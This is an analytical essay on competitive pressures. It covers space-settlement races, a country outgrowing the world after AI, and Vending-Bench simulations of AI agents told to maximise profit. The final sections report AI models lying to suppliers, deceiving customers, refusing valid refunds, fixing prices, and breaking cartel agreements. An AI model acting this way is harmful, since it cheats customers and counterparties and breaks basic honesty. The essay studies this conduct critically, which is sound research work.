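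This makes Carlsmith's hard case fairly narrow. He admitted that it was "a little cheat-sy" to pick a rival from all possible value systems, and Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely among the actors who would be negotiating. Hanson's model gives a reason to be less confident, because people who first expand for the sake of something else may come to value expansion for itself, and those who do will tend to get ahead.

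The limits on competition that Carlsmith favours would stop anyone from creating such actors, or keep them from growing strong enough to matter. They might cover settling space, reproduction, military power or even technical progress. He compared this to Cronus, who in myth ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Enforcers would have to act before an actor had done any harm, and watch existing groups whose values might drift as well as new ones. A civilisation that restrained itself this way might also lose to aliens that hadn't, although Carlsmith guesses that there are none within reach.

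The benefits are uncertain too. Locust-like actors would probably have to be very intelligent to outcompete other intelligent actors, and they might be conscious. They might also be more varied than a universe full of paperclips. Carlsmith still thought people shouldn't simply allow unlimited competition, because it could plausibly be very bad.

### Settling first and living well later

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, argued that people who want happy lives can compete almost perfectly with actors that spread like locusts. Those who want happy lives can spread at nearly full speed and wait until they reach the most distant galaxies before using resources to make people happy.

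To do this, they have to add instructions about what to do after the race. The instructions might add one part in a billion to the enormous store of data on navigation and manufacturing that a probe already needs, and that data weighs far less than the rest of the probe. Shulman estimated that the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth, which would leave it about four days behind after ten billion years. Ordinary accidents, such as a collision with a meteorite, would matter much more.

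Over an unlimited distance, even a trillionth would eventually decide the race. But the universe is expanding, so settlers can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Settlers also have less reason to burn resources as free galaxies run out. In Dai's terms, nobody who wants to use a galaxy would burn it when no other galaxy is left to win.

The selection Hanson describes also requires settlers' values to vary. Shulman pointed out that digital instructions can be copied with error correction, so they would change far less than genes do. A commenter agreed that the strategy could work for settlers with enough foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience.

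#### Concern for suffering

A wish to avoid suffering is harder to postpone than a wish to create happiness. Suppose two groups value happiness, but only one also cares about preventing suffering. Both can wait to create happy lives. But if the machines that build colonies can suffer, the group that cares about suffering has to deal with that before it launches them. It also has to prepare for conflicts with other settlers and guard against someone corrupting its probes' goals, since either could lead to suffering on a vast scale. The other group can skip much of this work.

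If the more careful people join the other group's project and argue for caution from within, they may slow it down and gradually lose influence over it. So the largest civilisations might end up with little concern for suffering, whether humans or aliens founded them.

The strength of this effect depends on how much a delay matters. Suppose the careful group launches a thousand years late. Over a billion light-years, it can make up the time if its probes travel faster than the other group's by a millionth of the speed of light. But if both groups' probes already travel at the highest possible speed, the careful group never catches up. It will also lose nearby stars that the other group's probes reach within the first thousand years.

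### How many resources the race would use

Greenblatt guessed that a space race would waste little. His impression was that a tiny fraction of one's resources is enough to send a huge number of probes at close to the maximum speed, but he said he hadn't studied the question seriously and could be wrong.

Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out the physics. He assumed that settlers can convert matter entirely into energy. If they make a fraction $f$ of their resources into probes and use the rest as fuel, the probes travel at

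$$v = c\sqrt{1 - f^2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. As an illustration, here are the choices open to settlers with resources equal to the mass of 100 probes, leaving out what the probes need to slow down when they arrive:

| Probes launched | Speed, as a percentage of light speed | Years behind a light beam after a million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86.6% | 155,000 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 5,000 |
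| 1 | 99.995% | 50 |

The last step reduces the number of probes from ten to one and raises the speed by only half a percent. But if the first to arrive keeps everything, a rival that started from the same place would gain a great deal by arriving 5,000 years earlier.

Other limits also cap the speed that settlers can buy. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe travelling at 99.5 percent of light speed has to start about twenty times as heavy as its payload to be able to stop. Collisions with dust become more destructive at higher speeds, and gas between the stars heats the probe. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed, though a long, thin probe could go faster.

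The resources needed to reach such speeds are small compared with what settlers could gain. Sandberg calculated that one solar system's worth of mass and energy could launch about 540 billion tonnes of probes, or about a billion 500-tonne probes, towards each star in a supercluster at around 96 percent of light speed. He concluded that large-scale settlement wouldn't waste a significant share of resources, which supports Greenblatt.

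#### Sending more ships

Dai accepted that extra speed eventually stops being worthwhile, but replied that rivals could still gain by sending more colony ships and warships to escort them. Sandberg's analysis is consistent with this. Once both sides have reached the speed limit, each extra probe adds a chance that one might arrive slightly earlier or survive when a rival's doesn't. Each side's chances then depend on how many probes it sends, much as in Dai's formula. In principle, this competition could use up any amount of resources.

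Dai's reply also depends on how far a probe can travel in one trip. If probes can fly directly to every galaxy within reach, most of the race is over after one round of launches, and settlers along the way have little left to race for. But if probes can fly only about ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies, and settlers can quickly convert a star into energy, then settlers in each new galaxy have unclaimed galaxies within range and a reason to burn much of their own to reach them first. This second case is closer to Hanson's model, in which short trips over many generations allow time for selection.

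#### Whether the richer side wins

Below the speed limit, the side with more resources wins everything in Sandberg's model if both sides start together and can see what the other is doing. It can send equally heavy but faster probes to the same places. A smaller side could concentrate on a few targets, but the larger side could match it there and still win. The one-percent AI would need surprise or secrecy to win anything, even if humans put only a tenth of their resources into the race, because they would still have 9.9 units to its 1.

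Spending everything at once can also be a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group heads straight for a star 200 light-years away at 83 percent of light speed and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group that launched immediately could reach only 55 percent of light speed and would take 361 years. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can arrive in 214 years, but it beats the richer group only if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years. The richer group could have used the same strategy, so the example shows the value of good timing more than an advantage of being poor. Hanson similarly found that, if seeds face a constant risk per light-year, frontier settlers shouldn't launch until growth at home begins to slow.

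### Holding a galaxy after reaching it

Settlers can stop racing and live well only if they can keep what they have. If a rival could easily take a galaxy from them, they would have to go on building weapons, and a locust-like actor would not want to end that arms race.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage in space. An attacker needs a lot of time and energy to send a large force across such great distances, while whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of the local resources for protection. On this estimate, letting locust-like actors compete freely would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. That figure assumes that others keep nearly everything if defence has the advantage and lose nearly everything if it doesn't.

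Sandberg gives another reason to expect attacks to fail. Defenders who can convert matter into energy can destroy a galaxy's resources before an invader can take them, so the invader loses whatever it spent on the attack. This deters an invader that wants the resources, but not one that mainly wants to stop others from having them, which might include an influence-only actor that cares about its share of resources but not the total.

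Greenblatt himself raised a major counterargument, that the most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be too large to dodge an attack. Owners would then have to either accept being easy targets or build less efficient structures, a drawback of defence that is easy to overlook. He also put the chance that advanced actors could cause vacuum decay at around 40 percent. Defending individual galaxies would not protect against vacuum decay, which an actor with very few resources might be able to cause.

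The dispute about the race therefore turns on several physical questions:

| Question | Answer that favours patient settlers | Answer that favours those who burn the most |
|---|---|---|
| How far can a probe fly in one trip? | To any reachable galaxy | Only to nearby galaxies |
| How quickly can settlers turn a star into fuel? | Over billions of years | Soon after they arrive |
| Is there a practical speed limit? | Yes, and few resources are needed to reach it | No, more fuel always wins |
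| Do extra probes win many more galaxies? | No, a few are enough | Yes, each adds a real chance |
| Can a small force hold a galaxy? | Yes | No |

Sandberg warned that settlers could use galaxies very wastefully after the race, even if the race itself uses little fuel. Most of the value of resources may lie in using them in the far future, and he wrote that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of $10^{30}$. A settler who fears an attack has a reason to use resources early, so weak defences could lead to much larger losses from early use than from the capture of galaxies.

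### What could end the competition

Hanson (2008) argues that which kinds of settlers prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains more fully what that coordination would take. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were often less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it.

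Assadi considers three conditions that could prevent this kind of future.

- **A world government.** It could ban practices that give an advantage but that almost nobody wants, such as burning galaxies for speed. It would need to include settlers in space, and to last. A government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would leave most of the future to competition.
- **Strong agreements between independent powers.** Assadi describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots and moved to a new one each day, with no outside authority to enforce the system. Powers in space might jointly build robots to enforce a treaty.
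- **A strong defensive advantage.** If a group can ignore its competitors and still keep what it has, it can live as it likes. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands were safe from farmers in this way.

Treaty robots would have to be trustworthy. Assadi cites a programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear inspection software for a fictional scenario. The software had to look sound but contain a hidden flaw. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Settlers who checked each other's probes before launch would face the same problem.

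Shulman's strategy fits Assadi's defensive condition. Settlers compete hard until they are safe, then turn to what they value. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe will help by cutting groups of galaxies off from each other. But Assadi points out that people would have to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future, and it isn't clear that they would be willing to.

If competition takes over whenever all three conditions are missing, the minimum chance of an evolutionary future is the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of no world government, a 50 percent chance of no strong agreement if there is no world government, and a 20 percent chance of no defensive advantage if there is neither. Multiplying these gives a minimum of 5 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. He argues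 that people can dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. He also warns that efforts to prevent such a future may fail or increase other risks.

An agreement about space is much easier to enforce before the probes leave. Sandberg notes that coordination can't be enforced over large distances, so bad rules, or none, could lead to major waste. But anyone who waits for an agreement risks losing the race to someone who launches first. A temporary ban on launches would give people time to negotiate, if they could detect a secret launch and send something faster after it.

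## A country that outgrows the rest of the world

A country might not need to fight or race anyone if its economy became far larger than all the others combined. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that this could happen after human-level AI. The leading country might produce over 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson thinks the United States or China likely could do this, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

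The owners who saved everything got ahead by reinvesting a larger fraction of their income than others did. In Davidson's argument, a country gets ahead mainly because it starts out larger.

### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects steady growth to end once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour by building more robots and computers, and the extra labour would produce more output. The result could be *superexponential growth*, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly, and the argument fails if they are right.

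Forethought's essay gives an example of two countries on the same growth path, one with 50 percent more output than the other. At today's growth rate of 3 percent, the smaller country is 14 years behind. It stays 14 years behind as growth speeds up, but the ratio of their outputs grows. Once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much.

A simple equation shows how this works:

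$$\frac{dY}{dt} = s k Y^{1+\phi}$$

Here $Y$ is a country's output, $s$ is its saving rate, and $k$ measures how much growth it gets from what it reinvests. The percentage growth rate is $s k Y^{\phi}$, so $\phi$ determines how much size speeds up growth. If $\phi$ is 0, size makes no difference. If $\phi$ is 1, as in Davidson's charts, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate, and its output follows

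$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - s k Y_0 t}$$

Output in this formula becomes infinite after $1/(s k Y_0)$ years. No real economy could get there, but the date is a useful marker. Suppose a leader has 60 units of output, the rest of the world has 40, both have the same $s$ and $k$, and the leader starts out growing by 3 percent a year. Its limit is then about 33 years away. (The calculations with this equation are illustrations, not Davidson's forecasts.)

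| Time covered to the leader's limit | Years passed | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's doubling time | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 23 years | 60% |
| 50% | 17 | 120 | 60 | 12 years | 67% |
| 90% | 30 | 600 | 100 | 2.3 years | 86% |
| 99% | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 12 weeks | 98% |

The leader's share rises by seven percentage points in the first 17 years, which might not alarm anyone, and then by twelve in the last three. Davidson finds it plausible that both AI labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double every few weeks.

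### When size beats single-mindedness

Whichever side has the larger $s k Y^{\phi}$ grows faster. If both sides have the same $k$ and $\phi$ is 0, a small actor that reinvests everything always gains on a large one that doesn't. If $\phi$ is 1 instead, the side that reinvests the larger total amount, $sY$, grows faster. A large economy can then spend most of its income on living well and still grow faster than a small rival that spends nothing on it.

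Suppose an actor with 1 percent of output reinvests everything and the other 99 percent belongs to people who reinvest a tenth. The small actor grows faster only if

$$1 > 0.1 \times 99^{\phi}$$

which requires $\phi$ to be below about 0.5. Below that value the small actor eventually overtakes, and above it the small actor falls further behind every year. The outcome never reverses along the way, because the side that starts out growing faster also gains in relative size, which widens the difference in growth.

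The threshold depends on how small the actor is and how much the others reinvest. An actor that reinvests everything overtakes the rest if $\phi$ is below these values:

| Actor's starting share | Others reinvest 10% | Others reinvest 25% | Others reinvest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 2.10 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

So if $\phi$ is 1, people who reinvest only a tenth are safe from a rival with 1 percent of output but not from one with 10 percent. The smaller rival would still overtake them if better technology gave it at least ten times as much growth as they get from each unit reinvested.

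Even below the threshold, the small actor needs a lot of room to grow. When the others reinvest a tenth, their output grows 1.7-fold before the small actor catches up if $\phi$ is 0, about ninefold if $\phi$ is 0.4, and 26-fold if it is 0.45. If the world ran out of land or energy before then, the large side would keep its lead.

### Why a country needs more than half of world output

The calculation so far treats each country as a closed economy. Davidson points out that countries which trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so the larger trading bloc pulls ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it refused to trade, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore has to start with more than half of world output. It can then outgrow the rest of the world without trading, which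 also gives it a strong position to negotiate the terms of any trade it wants.

Davidson uses Britain's growth to suggest how a country might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. The United States' output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. If that ratio also rose eightfold, the country would produce about 70 percent of the world total. For China, which he puts at around 20 percent of world output, the same calculation gives two thirds. The World Bank's *China* page lists the country's 2024 output as $18.7 trillion, which is about 17 percent of the IMF's figure for the world. Starting from that share, China would reach 62 percent.

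The British example is weak support, though. Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with only 8 percent of world output. The example shows that a small share can multiply, which is much easier than growing from a quarter of world output to most of it.

A group of allies might start with more than half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent. If any one of them left, the group would lose its majority, unless its lead in AI had already increased its share.

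Allies might also worry that their bloc will later split and leave some of them behind. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody forms a bloc at all. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The government seems the more reliable safeguard, because allies who agree about democracy can still disagree about who leads.

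### The price of refusing to trade

No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace those machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two thirds. In that case, the leader would keep its share of world output and still be on course to outgrow the rest. It might also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

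Davidson suggests that a few weeks of slower growth would be worth accepting for economic dominance. Whether the slowdown lasts only weeks depends on how fast the leader's economy is growing when it stops trading. In the model with $\phi$ at 1, an economy that falls to a third of its size needs about three of its earlier doubling times to recover. That is three weeks if output was doubling every week, three years if every year, and 67 years at today's growth rate of 3 percent. A leader therefore has a reason to keep trading until growth is very fast, but the longer it trades, the more its rivals can learn from it.

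The losses may also be unequal. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world's fell from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its lead.

### Keeping technology from spreading

One objection to Davidson's argument, which he finds fairly convincing, is that copying a technology is easier than discovering it. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made systems similar to its o1 model much easier to build just by announcing the model. A rival can also train its own AI on the outputs of one it pays to use, or buy a robot and take it apart.

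In the 60–40 example, the rest of the world keeps pace if copying lets it get one and a half times as much growth as the leader from each unit it reinvests. If the split had already reached 90–10, it would need nine times as much growth per unit as the leader. A wider gap gives the rest of the world more to copy, but relying on a late recovery would be unwise.

To stop the copying, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both companies gain, but the sale reduces America's share of future output, and neither company bears that loss. Davidson expects many such deals because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several American AI companies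 competed for the business, the German firm might even keep most of the profit.

A country's single-mindedness affects what it is willing to sell as well as how much it saves. A country that cared only about influence would refuse any sale that reduced its future share, even if refusing made it poorer, while one that also valued prosperity, freedom and good relations with other democracies would allow many such sales. Davidson thinks the United States is currently too divided in its aims to try to outgrow the rest of the world, but he can imagine a small group trying after seizing power with the help of obedient AI systems. He thinks the most likely route is that the United States and its allies extend today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

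A commenter thought Davidson was overestimating how fast technology would leak. If AI systems in one country invented things at a hundred times the human pace, and engineers elsewhere still needed months to work out how a new product was made, the product would be obsolete before they could copy it. Spies would also have fewer people to recruit once AI systems did the secret work. Davidson replied that engineers elsewhere would also have capable AI, either their own or bought from the leader, and that it would speed up copying. Their main disagreement was over how long the leader would have much better AI than everyone else. A six-month lead could be decisive if factories can multiply many times in that period, but it would matter much less if they take a year to double.

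### Physical limits and the sun's energy

Growth has to stop speeding up at some point, because energy and materials are limited and there is only so much technology to discover. In the 60–40 example, the leader reaches 98 percent of total output only after its own output has grown a hundredfold. If growth stopped after a tenfold increase, the leader would have 86 percent.

The leader might not keep even that. With the same saving rate and $k$, the rest of the world follows the leader's path with a delay of about 17 years. If the limit comes from technology and is the same for both, the rest of the world reaches it about 17 years after the leader, however large the gap was in between. Davidson accepts that such a lead would be temporary, unless the leader uses it to take something the others can't get later.

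He suggests the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone who stayed behind. If a country that produces 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of this energy and left the others their proportional share, its share of resources wouldn't increase, but the others could no longer catch up by copying its technology.

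Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system's energy. Under the contest function used earlier, this would require an exponent above about 5.4, so the contest would have to favour the larger side very strongly. That could happen if the first to arrive can keep everyone else out. But other countries would see what was at stake and might try to stop the leader before it launched. Davidson suggests the leader could try to reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

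### Investment and computing power in the United States and China

China reinvests much more of its output than the United States does. The IMF (2026) puts China's total investment at 38.8 percent of output in 2025. Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?*, which republishes World Bank data, gives 21.8 percent as the latest American figure. The think tank ITIF (2026) uses a narrower measure that leaves out housing and includes research and software. It finds that China invested 31 percent of its output in 2024 and the United States 17 percent. The gap is wider after subtracting wear and tear.

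The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment, share of output | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Productive investment, share of output | 17% | 31% |
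| Productive investment, adjusted for local prices | $5.1 trillion | $11.9 trillion |
| AI computing power added since 2022, share of world | 72% | about 10% |

If $\phi$ were 1 and both countries had the same $k$, the investment figures would put China ahead, since it invests 2.3 times as much in total. That ratio adjusts for lower prices in China. The adjustment makes sense for roads and locally made machines but less for imports such as advanced chips. At market exchange rates, 31 percent of China's output is about $5.8 trillion, only slightly more than the American total.

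Investment also doesn't yield the same growth everywhere. The IMF expects China's growth to slow from 5 percent in 2025 to 3.4 percent in 2030, even though investment stays at about 39 percent of output. This is the opposite of superexponential growth, because the same rate of investment adds proportionally less as the economy gets larger. A high saving rate would help China outgrow the world only if AI and robots reversed that pattern.

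The American lead in computing might give the United States a higher $k$ if AI became the main source of new technology. The size of the lead is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but it could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds. But even if China's share were twice Epoch AI's estimate, the United States would have more than three times as much computing power as China.

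China can't quickly close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. This suggests that ending the chip trade would hurt China more than the United States, whereas in Davidson's simple case everyone's output falls by the same fraction.

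The United States still produces about a quarter of world output, and this evidence does not imply that its share will soon reach 72 percent. AI systems running in American data centres can raise output in any country whose firms pay to use them. The investment figures are also weak evidence of how much either country wants influence, because a company that builds a factory usually wants the profit and would often build it abroad if the profit were higher there.

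### One company instead of a country

A company could act with a single purpose more easily than a country could, and it could refuse any deal that would help its competitors catch up. Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world.

The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would also have to build more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up. In Davidson's example, it spends $1 trillion on robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of capital. If its monopoly lasts another nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

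Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after human-level AI. At that rate the company would need between eight and nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew. He later decided that he should have started counting after AI had improved its own software as far as it could, when robots might multiply faster. He still thought the company was unlikely to succeed, but he was less confident.

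The threshold formula shows how much the company would need from its AI. The company has 1/400 as much capital as everyone else combined. Suppose it reinvests everything, the others reinvest a quarter, and growth depends on capital in the same way as it did on output. If $\phi$ is 1, each unit the company reinvests would have to produce more than a hundred times as much growth as each unit the others reinvest.

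No company is close to the monopoly it would need. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. But the five compete with one another. Suppliers would also have some power. Davidson pointed out that ASML could demand a large part of the profits from any new chipmaking machines, or wait a few months and work with the second-best AI company instead.

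### Whether rivals would let it happen

Davidson set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that he had also overlooked nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both can threaten it with nuclear attack. A country could therefore produce 99 percent of world output and still have much less than 99 percent of the control.

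Davidson agreed that this was an oversight. One answer raised in the same discussion is that a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, or would move so much of its industry into space that an attack on Earth mattered less. But rivals who expected to lose their deterrent would have a strong reason to act while they still had it, so the leader's rise would probably not stay peaceful.

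Rivals trying to stop the leader would have to act on a forecast, because its growth might look like ordinary success until a few years before it became dominant. The leader's nuclear weapons would also make attacking it very dangerous, so rivals might prefer an embargo. An embargo would do the most damage early on, while the leader still needed machines and materials from abroad.

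## AI agents told to maximise profit

Davidson's leading country gets ahead partly by refusing deals that would help its rivals. An actor might also get ahead by using methods that its rivals refuse, such as lying to suppliers or fixing prices. Carlsmith worries that good values may be a handicap in competition, and the humans in Christiano's one-percent example may rule out some profitable methods on principle. If scruples reduce profits enough, an actor without them will pull ahead even if it saves no more than anyone else.

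Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has tested many AI models in a situation where dishonesty could increase profit. In the simulation described in *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers overcharge or cheat, and others go out of business. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

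The model is told that its main goal is to maximise profit and that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the average final balance over several runs, usually five. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance.

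### Final balances and conduct

The table shows balances from the single-player game and conduct that Andon Labs observed in either game. The most recent results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and xAI makes Grok.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
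| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored valid refund requests, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived suppliers and customers, fixed prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price agreement and then broke it |
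| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Astra, the most profitable model, was also among the most honest. Its lead of about $4,300 over Opus 5 is larger than Andon Labs' margins of error for the two models (about $1,100 and $2,100). Its lead over GPT-6 Sol is only about $1,100, so those two may be equally good at the game. Honesty doesn't predict a high balance, since GPT-5.5 was honest but finished well below several models that lied.

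Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This avoids counting memory errors as lies, but it may miss some real lies.

It is hard to infer from such a table how much profit a model's scruples cost it. For example, Andon Labs found that Opus 5 suggested or entered a price-fixing deal in each of its six Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always decided against it. Opus 5.5 also earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5 in the single-player game, but refusing to collude can't explain that difference, because a model playing alone has no rivals to fix prices with.

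### What the lies and refusals earned

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. According to Andon Labs, the new supplier matched the invented price. The lie saved Opus 5.5 up to 35 cents a soda. Opus 5.5 would have had to buy almost 18,000 sodas at that saving to close its $6,280 gap with Astra.

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives rough figures for Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, which avoided hundreds of dollars in refunds and got a supplier to cut its prices by 40 percent. It ended with $8,018 on average, about $2,540 more than the previous record holder, Google's Gemini 3. If it saved $400 on refunds, that would explain only about a sixth of its lead.

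The price cut could matter more. If a can sells for $2 and its cost falls from $1.00 to $0.60, the profit per can rises by 40 percent. But an honest buyer could get a lower price by bargaining hard or finding another supplier, so dishonesty may not account for the whole reduction.

Small gains from dishonesty could still matter if they compound. $400 is about 5 percent of Opus 4.6's final balance. Suppose scruples reduce an honest owner's annual return by that proportion, from 10 percent to 9.5, while an unscrupulous rival earns the full 10 percent. If both reinvest everything, the rival's wealth relative to the honest owner's would double in about 152 years. With returns of 100 and 95 percent, it would double in about 27 years.

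Better business decisions could be worth far more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, about four times what Astra earned.

### A better-behaved model that earned less

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, and showed none of their deception. It also made much less money than they did, which might seem to show that scruples reduce profit.

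Most of the losses Andon Labs describes came from bad decisions. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and didn't lower the price even after sales stopped. A model could avoid all of these mistakes without deceiving anyone.

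Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, sometimes by inventing quotes from other suppliers. Some of the difference may therefore be due to Opus 4.8 being more honest, but the results don't show how much.

Andon Labs also ran Opus 4.8 at a lower setting for how much it reasons before acting, and it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory and forced it to condense its records more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this caused it to lose useful information. The comparison varies only how much the same model reasons, so it mainly shows that a factor unrelated to ethics can have a large effect on profit.

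Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena games in which Fable 5, another Claude model, was the only model to start price cartels. It still finished behind Opus 4.8, which accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5, which never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

### Breaking agreements in the Arena

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Opus 5 compete with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The models knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it punish Opus.

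Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's average balance in this contest as $11,182, but that was its score when playing alone. TechFeed reports the following Arena results:

| Model | Approximate balance | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,200 | 1 |

The model that broke the most agreements came a close second, and the one that broke the fewest came a distant last. Some of Kimi's losses may have come from trusting the others. Opus secretly abandoned one of their agreements, and for a week Kimi faced lower prices from both rivals without knowing that the deal was over.

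Sol might cheat because it can earn much more for a day by undercutting the other sellers. Suppose every customer buys the cheapest drink, and sellers with the same price split the customers equally. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per customer, averaged over all customers. If Sol cuts its price to $2.14, it takes every sale and earns 64 cents per customer. If the others match that price a day later, Sol earns only a third of a cent less per customer than under the agreement, and its gain from one day of cheating would cover that loss for about four months. If the others instead started a price war that wiped out all profit, the gain would cover only about two days.

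Customers pay for such an agreement, so keeping it is not a scruple in the usual sense. A business that wanted to treat both rivals and customers fairly would refuse to join. None of the three models colluded in the September Arena games. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 averaged about $8,000 each. GPT-6 Sol had also earned the most when playing alone, which again suggests that ability largely determined who won.

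### The same agent with and without moral constraints

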